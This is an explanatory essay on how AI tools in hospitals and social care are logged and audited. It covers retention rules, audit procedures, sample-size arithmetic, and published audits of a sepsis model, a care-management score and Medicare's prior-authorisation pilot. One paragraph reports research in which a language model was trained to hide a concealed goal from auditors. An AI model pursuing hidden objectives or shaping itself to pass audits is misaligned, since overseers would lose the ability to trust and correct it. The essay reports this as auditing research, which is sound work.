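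Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the minimum. Both duties cover only logs the organisation controls, so a hospital whose logs are stored on the supplier's computers should secure access to them in its contract.

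These duties require logging events, but not necessarily keeping the inputs. A hospital could keep a log entry for six months showing that the tool wrote a summary at 14:25 on 3 March, and delete the recording much sooner.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures happen in the handover between them. The paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one to the other, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone checked it, how misunderstandings were repaired, and who was responsible for the final decision. In Mrs Hale's case, such a log might show that a tool meant only to make proposals had in effect been deciding. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and a court case about an airline's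 chatbot, but neither example shows whether busy staff would fill in the extra fields. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly regards an organisation chart as inadequate evidence of human oversight. It wants a named reviewer, a statement of their authority to decide, the triggers for intervention, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires "audit controls", meaning ways to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. The rule does not specify which fields to record. Hospitals mostly use these controls to check who opened a patient's file, for example when they suspect that an employee looked up a neighbour. Such a log would show that a nurse opened a patient's AI-generated summary at 15:47, but it wouldn't have to include the prompt or model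 version used to produce the summary.

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has two relevant formats. An AuditEvent records who did what, to which record, when, and whether it succeeded. A Provenance entry is attached to a piece of data and describes where it came from. For Mrs Hale's summary, the entry could name the transcript as the source, the tool as author and the nurse as verifier. It can also carry a digital signature. Both formats allow software to be the actor, and a linked entry can give the software's version.

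Neither format has standard fields for the prompt, the temperature or the raw output before editing. Developers can add these as extensions or linked documents, but suppliers may do this differently, and an auditor's software would have no standard place to find them. Even a complete log would show the model's inputs and outputs, but not which inputs the model relied on.

### Event recorders for care robots

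An investigator needs more than words to understand an accident involving a robot. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Winfield and other colleagues published a draft open standard for such a recorder in social robots in 2022.

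In one scenario, an older woman has an assisted-living robot that is supposed to call for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, but no one has received a call. The sensor may have failed, the software may have decided that she was asleep, or the call may not have gone through. Each problem has a different remedy. An investigator could tell which one occurred from time-stamped records of the sensor readings, the software's decision and any attempted call.

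Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets out separate levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers such as lawyers. A buyer could require a care robot to reach, say, level 3 for investigators, but the standard does not specify which level a given robot needs. A recorder in someone's home raises a much bigger privacy problem than a 20-minute recording on a ward, because it could capture everything that happens near the robot, including visits and arguments.

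### What social workers find in AI-written records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription in social work in *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026). Its researchers interviewed people from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* describes the participants as 39 social workers, plus senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools, but co-author Oliver Bruff said in the CELCIS webinar that the 39 interviews were mostly with social workers and the rest with managers and outside experts. The researchers grouped what people said into themes.

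Almost all the social workers thought the tools helped them. Some saved several hours a week, and some could keep normal working hours for the first time in years. They also found serious errors. One social worker's AI-written record described signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. She removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other records had wrong names or mistakes in transcribing people with strong accents. One tool wrote about the weather or someone's pets when the social worker wanted the record to focus on parents whose arguments were distressing a child. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

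Some social workers checked the text line by line and saved no time, while others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Nobody reported uncorrected errors in their own records, but some had seen what they thought were AI errors in colleagues' work. This is consistent with people missing errors in their own records, because they can't report errors they haven't noticed.

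The interviews show that these errors happen, but not how often. Bruff said the frequency is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate the tools by time saved. Imogen Parker, also of the Institute, points out that a tool's record might still be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, Parker (2026) adds that 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025, so even a low error rate could affect many people.

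The Institute wants AI-written care records to be easy to identify. NHS England already recommends adding a line to say that a letter was written with an AI scribe and reviewed by a professional. This helps a judge or a later social worker, but it doesn't show whether the review was a two-minute skim or an hour's work. A log of how long the summary was open and what the reviewer changed would give a better idea of how thorough the review was. The log would be imperfect, since someone might leave a document open while on the phone, and staff could reasonably object if managers used it to monitor them.

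People who draw on services care whether a social worker checks an AI summary. In the webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a needs assessment with either handwritten notes, an AI summary that a social worker checked, or an AI summary with no mention of a check. The last version scored far worse on almost every measure. Carers rated the checked AI summary as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating someone as a person.

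### How long recordings last

NHS England's information governance advice is that an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. In its sample script, staff tell patients that deletion will follow this check.

Councils that use Magic Notes generally keep recordings or transcripts for one to three months. Nottingham City Council has Beam delete the transcript after 28 days. The period is 30 days or one month in Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes* and in the notices of Cornwall Council, Camden Council and, for children's services, Tameside Council (2025). Herefordshire Council allows 50 days, Bromley Council 60 and Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council (2026) up to 70. Bedford Borough Council, Conwy County Borough Council and Dumfries and Galloway allow up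 to 90. These councils are not a random sample, but the range is close to what Beam itself describes, which is normally 30 to 60 days and sometimes longer. The final note goes into the council's case records, which have much longer retention periods.

The table applies three of these policies to Mrs Hale's conversation on 3 March. The Care Act's statutory guidance suggests a light-touch first review six to eight weeks after the council signs off a plan, and the ombudsman for English councils normally accepts complaints for up to 12 months. The other dates are invented.

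| When someone might check | Deleted at sign-off | Deleted after 30 days | Deleted after 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daughter questions the plan, 20 March | No recording | Recording available | Recording available |
| First review, 14 to 28 April | No recording | No recording | Recording available |
| Audit of the spring's discharges, July | No recording | No recording | No recording |
| Complaint to the ombudsman, November | No recording | No recording | No recording |

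After deletion, the council can still ask Mrs Hale how often her daughter visits. Asking her would correct this mistake and should be the first step. It would work less well if the person had dementia, or if the council needed to know what someone said on a particular day, as in the case of the invented suicidal thoughts. It also would not show whether the tool or the nurse had made the mistake.

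The raw summary may disappear as well. Nottinghamshire's staff copy the summary into the case system and edit it there, and some councils delete everything held in Magic Notes after a set period. Once the original is deleted, only the edited text is left, and nobody can count how often staff corrected the tool's summaries or how often the summaries needed correcting.

NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion if someone asks for a copy of their data. But Mrs Hale would have to know about the recording and suspect a problem before it was due to be deleted.

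NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is harder to follow if recordings are deleted immediately. It recommends that hospitals keep auditing documentation, and that they collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also tells buyers to ask how long the product keeps audio, transcripts, user interactions and final outputs for review and audit. To carry out these audits, a hospital will have to keep at least some recordings under the exception for safety monitoring.

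### Full logs and privacy

Organisations have good reasons to delete recordings. People tell nurses and social workers about abuse, debt, incontinence and their relatives, and most of this is irrelevant to any later check. A stolen archive would do great harm, and a voice is hard to make anonymous. Data protection law also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Bruff reported that some children are already uncomfortable with recording devices because of police interviews. They may say less if they know the council will keep the audio for years.

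Keeping records for only a short time limits the damage from a breach, but they should be kept long enough for the checks people are likely to make. Thirty days seems too short for a care plan if the first review comes after six weeks. Ninety days would cover that review, and a complaint or incident could automatically extend the period for that case.

Sampling would let a hospital measure errors without keeping every recording. If it records 5,000 conversations a year and keeps a random 2% of them for longer, it has 100 to check. If reviewers find serious errors in eight of the summaries, the error rate is probably between 4% and 15%, which is precise enough to show that the tool needs attention. The software has to choose the sample, because staff might avoid difficult conversations or careless summaries. Sampling would be unlikely to help Mrs Hale, whose recording would have only a one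 in fifty chance of being included.

**Restricted access** reduces the risk from the recordings that remain, but it can also prevent independent checking. Beam's *Talking to clients/service users* suggests telling people that in most cases only the person taking the notes can access the recording. This keeps curious colleagues from listening to Mrs Hale's recording, but the only person who can listen is then the one whose check an auditor may want to examine. It would be better to also give a named auditor or investigator access for a stated purpose, and to log each time they listened.

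The hospital could also have the tool store only the few seconds of audio behind each statement that affects the hours, and delete the rest. Mrs Hale's file would then include her saying that her daughter comes on Sundays, but not what she said about her marriage. This depends on the tool choosing the right extract. If the tool invented a statement, there may be no audio to keep, but the nurse would at least see that the extract was missing and know to ask.

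The prompt, model versions, settings, tool calls and times are much less sensitive than the audio, although some contain facts about the patient. The hospital could reasonably keep them and the raw summary for as long as the care plan can still be challenged. It should store the raw summary separately from the care record and mark it as unverified, so that nobody later mistakes an invented sentence about suicidal thoughts for part of the patient's history.

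## How an audit of a system in use is carried out

If Mrs Hale complains, an investigator can use these records to work out what went wrong in her case. The hospital would use a July audit to find out how often the tool misstated patients' circumstances that spring, which patients it served worst, and what to change.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for auditing a system in use. It has separate tasks for the developer, who can change the AI, and the hospital, which usually can't. Liu and colleagues adapted the procedure from a method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for internal audits. The paper's running example is an audit of a system that finds hip fractures on X-rays.

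### Scope, map and failure analysis

The auditors begin by writing down what the system is for and what good it should do. The fracture detector was meant to find fractures near the hip, after which the hospital would admit the patient under the orthopaedic team. The hospital hoped for faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The discharge tool might be intended to propose hours of care for a nurse to review. If the sign-off times show that nurses usually confirm a plan within a minute, they are no longer using the tool as intended, and the auditors should look more closely at what nurses miss. The auditors should also name outcomes that must never happen, such as sending home someone who can't get out of bed with no visits arranged.

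Next, they map the system and the care around it. For the discharge tool, the map would start with the conversation, follow the transcript, old notes, summary, falls score and hours calculator, and end with the nurse and the council. Problems can start before the software does anything, for example if the ward is noisy or the patient is hard of hearing. The map also shows who might catch an error later. The council sees only the finished plan, so probably nobody would notice the error in Mrs Hale's case until a care worker arrived at her home.

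The auditors then list what could go wrong at each step and rank the items, a technique that engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. The ranking combines how bad a failure would be, how often it is likely to happen, and how hard it is to notice. An invented version for the discharge tool, with each item scored from 1 to 4 and the scores multiplied, might look like this:

| Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
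| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary repeats an outdated fact about help at home | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Speech software drops the word "not" | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Falls score misses a sedative listed under a brand name | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Summary includes small talk | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The products only help the auditors decide what to test first. An item that scores 36 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 18, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any number as a threshold for safety. The fracture auditors left out the third column because staff would have struggled to notice most of the failures, so nearly every item would have had the same score in it.

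### Evidence, tests and response

Before testing, the auditors collect the system's documents, data and earlier test results, separately for each component if there are several. The training data themselves are a low priority, because a neural network can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still do badly in use. A description of who was in those data is more useful because it suggests which patients the system may work poorly for.

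Auditors often find it harder to establish what the right output would have been. They can check a discharge summary against the recording, if one survives. They can count falls, but a high risk score may lead to extra help that prevents a fall, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. For the weekly hours, they can check only whether the tool applied the council's rule to correct facts.

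Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of test. One is to read through the errors and look for what they have in common. The fracture detector was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but its errors included surprisingly many patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. The auditors then labelled every such patient in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them. An auditor of the discharge tool might read the faulty summaries and see that most came from patients with an old assessment on file. The auditor would then check all the patients with old assessments, including those whose summaries had looked fine.

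Another test is to compare the tool's performance across groups chosen in advance. These are usually based on age, sex and ethnicity, but the most revealing group may be specific to the task. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays of patients who already had a chest drain, but only 0.77 on those without one. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) The model had partly learned to recognise the drain, which is the treatment. For the discharge tool, it would make sense to compare patients who used an interpreter with those who didn't, and patients who answered for themselves with those whose relatives answered. If auditors make 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if the tool treats all the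 groups alike, so they need to confirm a suspicious difference in a larger sample.

In the remaining test, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial, the auditors deliberately change the inputs to try to make the system fail. They could invent 50 conversations, add a contradictory old assessment to each patient's notes, and count how often the summary follows the wrong source.

The developer can respond to the results by retraining the model, changing the warning threshold, or narrowing the intended use. The hospital can add human checks, stop using the tool for some patients, or withdraw it. The fracture auditors suggested excluding patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem, though such exclusions could leave some groups with a worse service. A hospital can also agree a "hard stop" beforehand, such as suspending the hours proposal if more than 2% of a month's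 sampled summaries misstate the help someone has at home. These measures don't help people who already have a bad plan, so someone also has to go back to them.

Liu and colleagues did not compare hospitals that follow the procedure with hospitals that don't, so its effect on patients is unknown.

### Who does the audit

In an internal audit, a developer or hospital examines its own system. In a contracted audit, it pays an outside firm to examine the system. An independent auditor answers to neither the developer nor the hospital and can publish findings without their permission.

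Internal auditors know the ward and can usually get the records, but they may hesitate to embarrass their employer. A contracted firm brings skills the hospital lacks, although the hospital normally decides what the firm examines and who reads the report. The hospital could make such an audit more credible by letting the firm draw the sample and promising to publish the result. Independent auditors have the least reason to go easy on the hospital, but they often get less access than internal auditors or contracted firms.

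An auditor can also be independent of one party but not another. A hospital's own staff can judge the developer's software fairly freely, but may be less willing to report that their colleagues sign plans without reading them. Liu and colleagues would like developers and users to audit together, but leave open who should lead, because the work needs computing and clinical skills that medical schools don't teach in combination.

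### What each level of access allows

An auditor may see only a system's outputs, or its documents and logs as well, or even the internals of its models. For the discharge tool, the differences would be roughly these:

| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would stay uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs, with patient outcomes and the ability to submit new cases | How often summaries are wrong; whether some groups get more errors; whether changing a fact changes the hours | Which step caused an error; failures that nobody thought to test |
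| Documents and logs | What the developer trained the falls score to predict; which notes and model version went into a bad summary; how long the nurse had it open | Whether the model relied on a particular note, unless the auditor can also rerun the tool |
| Model internals | Whether the falls model has learned a misleading shortcut; which unusual inputs make it fail | Whether nurses catch the errors; whether patients come to harm |

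Researchers disagree about how much auditors gain from access to a model's code and parameters. Liu and colleagues think auditors can learn most of the same things through black-box access, which means submitting new cases and reading the outputs. Commercial secrecy usually rules out access to the code and parameters anyway. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that an auditor who can only submit cases finds only the failures those cases trigger, can't study the components separately, and learns little about how to fix a fault. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. They suggest that developers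 could protect their secrets by having auditors work on site or through restricted connections.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic offers some evidence that deeper access to a model helps auditors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. But four teams is a tiny sample, and because the successful teams had both kinds of extra access, the experiment doesn't show that access to the internals made the difference.

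Both sides may be right, because different audits need different access. A hospital that wants to know how often ordinary discharge summaries contain serious errors can find out from outputs and recordings. A regulator that worries about a rare failure, or about a developer who has trained the model to please auditors, has much stronger reason to demand access to the model's internals. Most hospitals would gain more from the middle row of the table.

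### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose auditors compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with their recordings and find no serious errors. The tool might still make them. If its true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n summaries is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which the chance of finding no serious errors in n summaries falls to 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean summaries are compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, which would mean 50 serious errors a year at a hospital with 5,000 annual discharges.

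| Summaries checked, with no serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors that rate would cause in 100,000 discharges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 15% | 15,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

(The 3/n shortcut is slightly too high for very small samples, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

A random sample is a poor way to look for rare harms. If the tool invents a dangerous statement in one summary out of 1,000, auditors who check 300 have about a 74% chance of seeing none. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 clean summaries, which is six years of the hospital's discharges. Incident reports and deliberately difficult test cases are more likely to reveal such failures, although neither shows how common they are. A language model could read far more summaries than a person, but it would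 need auditing too.

The same arithmetic applies to small groups. If 6% of patients use an interpreter, a random sample of 300 summaries will include about 18 of theirs. Even if auditors find no errors in those 18, the error rate for these patients could still be as high as 15%. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the auditors would have to check 300 of these patients' summaries, which is all the hospital produces for them in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% error rate in one group and a 5% rate in another, auditors need about 435 summaries from each group.

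This assumes that the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.25% even when they find no errors in 300 summaries. If the hospital has deleted the recordings, the reviewers may catch hardly any errors, because an invented sentence can look normal.

### A care-management score and the wrong target

The best-known audit of a healthcare algorithm is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They studied a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex needs. At the hospital they examined, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients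 to their medical records.

Among patients at that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients among those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The score did not use race, but the developer had trained it to predict the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. An auditor who tested only how well the score predicted costs would have passed it, because it predicted them about equally well for both groups.

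The developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients by 84%. The experiment doesn't show whether hospitals ever received the improved score. Under the federal nondiscrimination rule, healthcare organisations are now expected to look for decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but checking the inputs for race would not have flagged this score for racial bias.

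### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to treat within hours. Epic's record software includes a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

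The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. At a warning threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

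Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. The objection is fair for one hospital's figures, but it also means that buyers could learn little from the published accuracy about how the model would perform in their own hospitals. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its definition of sepsis onset and recommending that hospitals train the new version on their own patients before using it.

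### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain procedures, and receive a share of the money saved when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. A human clinician must review every refusal.

In March the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites officials as the source of the Texas approval rates given earlier, 62% at first and 84% after human review. At those rates, 1,000 requests would result in 620 approvals at first, 220 more after review, and 160 refusals.

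If the AI is meant to approve the easy requests and pass the rest to clinicians, those 220 should not be counted as its mistakes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission", which leaves it unclear how far the software decided alone. To find the real error rates, clinicians with no stake in the savings would have to re-examine separate random samples of the 160 refusals and the 620 early approvals. Successful appeals would not be a good substitute, because many patients never appeal.

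The lawsuit produced records in stages. In the latest release, on 27 October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, published more than 800 pages. They include requests for information or for corrective action plans that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, sent to four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters:

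| Company and state | Date (2026) | What CMS objected to | Company's written reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old; the limit was three days | Took responsibility; had fixed most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal not working by an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters to providers or patients | Technical faults; meeting deadlines by 28 February |
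| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |

These letters are good evidence that CMS was watching and had some power to force a response, since it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. But they mostly concern late or missing paperwork, and as Hanson points out, they don't establish whether any patient lost care they needed. EFF's list of the released documents includes a guide to auditing the companies, but no results of tests for accuracy or bias. In June, Democrats had written to CMS to press for more data because they were concerned that the pilot was delaying care (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

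Approval rates alone can mislead. In September, EFF reported on earlier records showing that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not fully tested and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Anyone who compared Ohio's approvals with another state's without knowing this might have concluded that Innovaccer's AI was more likely to approve requests. The same records show that poor quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, which may be a weak deterrent when the company also earns money from refusals.

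### What these audits needed from the systems

The hospital where Wong and colleagues worked had stored the model's scores and knew which patients developed sepsis, so they could test the model without seeing inside it. Obermeyer and colleagues could likewise show from scores and medical records that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. To explain the bias and help correct it, they also had to know what the developer had trained the score to predict, which a good model card should disclose. Both teams needed stored outputs that they could match to patients, but neither needed a system otherwise designed for audit.

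The only measured effect of the Medicare pilot also comes from outcome data. Hannah Neprash and colleagues used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country (University of Minnesota, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*). Epidural steroid injections for back pain fell by 15%, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that Medicare had planned to include but left out did not fall significantly. For the injections, the drop shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. The researchers needed nothing from the companies, but they couldn't tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

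To answer that, an auditor would need each request, the AI's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the reason for it. The design mattered here, because the records that exposed the late letters came from reporting that CMS had built into the pilot, but outsiders still had to sue to see those records.

Outcome data would be even less useful for auditing the discharge tool. A person who receives too few hours of care may go without baths or stay in bed, and no hospital database will record it. Auditors would have to compare summaries with recordings or visit people at home.

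### How many organisations check, and whether anything changes

Many American hospitals say they test their predictive tools. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money, and those belonging to a larger group, were more likely to run these checks. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), the federal health IT office reported that in 2024, 82% had evaluated accuracy, 74% had evaluated bias, and 79% had monitored a tool after introducing it. The two analyses may count evaluations differently, so the gap between their figures could overstate the improvement.

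Hospitals reported all of this about themselves, and one that answered yes could have run a study like Wong's or only glanced at the developer's slides. The survey also did not measure how often a hospital changed or dropped a tool as a result. No comparable count seems to exist for English councils. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews suggest that councils mostly judge AI transcription by the time it saves, which does not show whether a transcript contains invented sentences.

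The audits described here led to some fixes. The care-management developer tested a better target, Epic rebuilt its model, and two of Medicare's contractors reported fixing their problems within weeks. Each was under pressure from public criticism or a paying customer, and it is hard to know what the companies would have done anyway.

The clearest comparison is from outside healthcare. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit showing that face-analysis software from three named companies often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the software for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had reduced their error rates for this group by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not covered by the first audit had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group. Researchers could do the same with hospital AI by publishing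 audits of some products and later retesting them alongside products they had left out.

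## How modular systems are built and why they are said to be easier to audit

Many developers argue that modular systems are easier to audit, although the audits of the sepsis model and the care-management score needed no particular software design. In a modular system, separate parts do separate tasks and pass defined outputs to one another. Mrs Hale's discharge tool, for example, has separate parts for the transcript, the summary, the falls score and the number of hours. An end-to-end model would go from the recording to the number of hours in one step.

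Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, write that modular designs are easier to validate and audit, and that developers can more easily reuse them for other kinds of operation. Their chapter, which reviews AI that analyses video of operations, supports this with one example but no test of auditing. How plausible the claim is depends partly on what the modules pass to each other, which varies a lot between designs.

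### An eye scan, a tissue map and a referral

Optical coherence tomography uses near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the retina, at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads these scans and suggests how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. The team came mainly from DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London.

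The system consists of two neural networks. The first assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. To train it, people labelled parts of 877 scans by hand, usually about three of the 128 slices in each. The second network receives only the resulting tissue map. It recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only, and estimates the probability of several eye diseases. It learned to do this from 14,884 maps paired with the patients' diagnoses and the right referral decisions.

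A clinician can compare the map with the scan to see whether the first network has marked fluid where there isn't any. Some regions are too blurred for anyone to label with confidence, so the system runs five copies of the first network, which tend to disagree in those places. Clinicians can view the alternative maps as a video. But they can't see why a given map led to an urgent referral, because the second network is no easier to interpret than any other neural network.

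The system recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best of eight human experts, given only the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The team also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral, and its error rate was also 5.5%, so the readable intermediate step did not reduce accuracy on this task.

### A short list of named findings

In concept bottleneck models, the first part passes on much less than a map, and the second part works only from a fixed list of named findings. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays. The first part estimated ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second used those estimates to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. The model graded the knees about as accurately as an ordinary neural network.

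The list also lets people intervene. If a radiologist disagrees with the model's value for bone spurs, she can change it and the second part will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's estimates with radiologists' recorded readings. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

### A language model surrounded by rules

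Ghawate and Patil (2026), in *CareGraph*, describe a system that summarises a person's health records and suggests questions to discuss with a doctor. Fixed rules do most of the work, and the language model (GPT-5.6) writes the text:

1. Software gathers the person's laboratory results, medicines, symptoms and other records.
2. One rule classifies the trend in each laboratory test, and another lists relevant information that is missing.
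3. Software links these facts in a graph, which stores the row of the original record that each one came from.
4. The facts go into a registry, where each has its own identifier.
5. The language model writes findings and next steps from the approved facts, and must attach at least one identifier to each.
6. A validator checks that the identifiers exist.
7. Safety rules remove or block sentences that, for example, diagnose a disease or change a medicine.
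8. The summary reaches the reader only if it has passed every check.

The trend rule is simple enough to redo by hand. It needs at least three measurements spread over at least a year. It fits a straight line to them and calculates

score = slope × time span ÷ size of the first value

A score above 0.08 counts as rising, one below −0.08 as falling, and anything between as stable. Suppose someone's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 100, 104 and 120 in three yearly tests. The fitted line rises by 10 a year, or 20 over two years, so the score is 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20, which counts as rising.

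The validator's test is equally exact. If K is the set of approved facts for this patient, then every finding z must satisfy

evidence(z) ≠ ∅ and evidence(z) ⊆ K

To pass the validator, a finding must cite at least one fact, and every fact it cites must be on the approved list. A program can check this every time, but the check does not test whether the sentence agrees with the fact. Higher creatinine usually means that the kidneys are working less well, but a finding that said "your kidneys are improving" and cited the rise in creatinine would pass. Ghawate and Patil acknowledge this limit.

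### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a multi-agent system for diagnosing difficult cases, which Harsha Nori and colleagues describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, and one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Another objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for mistakes. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. If it asks a question or orders tests, it receives the results and discusses the case again.

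These roles exchange only ordinary text. On 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the panel running on OpenAI's o3 model was right about 80% of the time, with tests that would have cost roughly $2,400 per case. The same model alone was right about 79% of the time, with tests that would have cost about $7,850 per case. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), also credited this kind of orchestration with promoting auditability, though the experiments measured accuracy and cost.

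An auditor would find different things in the records of each design:

| Design | What passes between the parts | What the auditor could check | What would stay obscure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye-scan system | A tissue map | Whether the map matches the scan | How the map led to the referral |
| Concept bottleneck model | A list of named findings, usually as probabilities | Whether each finding is right | Whether the numbers also carry other information |
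| CareGraph | Facts with identifiers | The trend calculation; whether a cited fact exists and supports the sentence | Why the language model chose some facts and left out others |
| MAI-DxO | Written discussion | Which tests the panel considered, and what objections it raised | Whether the discussion determined the diagnosis |

### The argument in five premises

Developers rarely spell out why a design like these should help an auditor. The argument seems to need five premises:

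- **People can read what passes between the parts.** Mascagni and colleagues want developers to break complex tasks into simpler ones whose outputs people can inspect.
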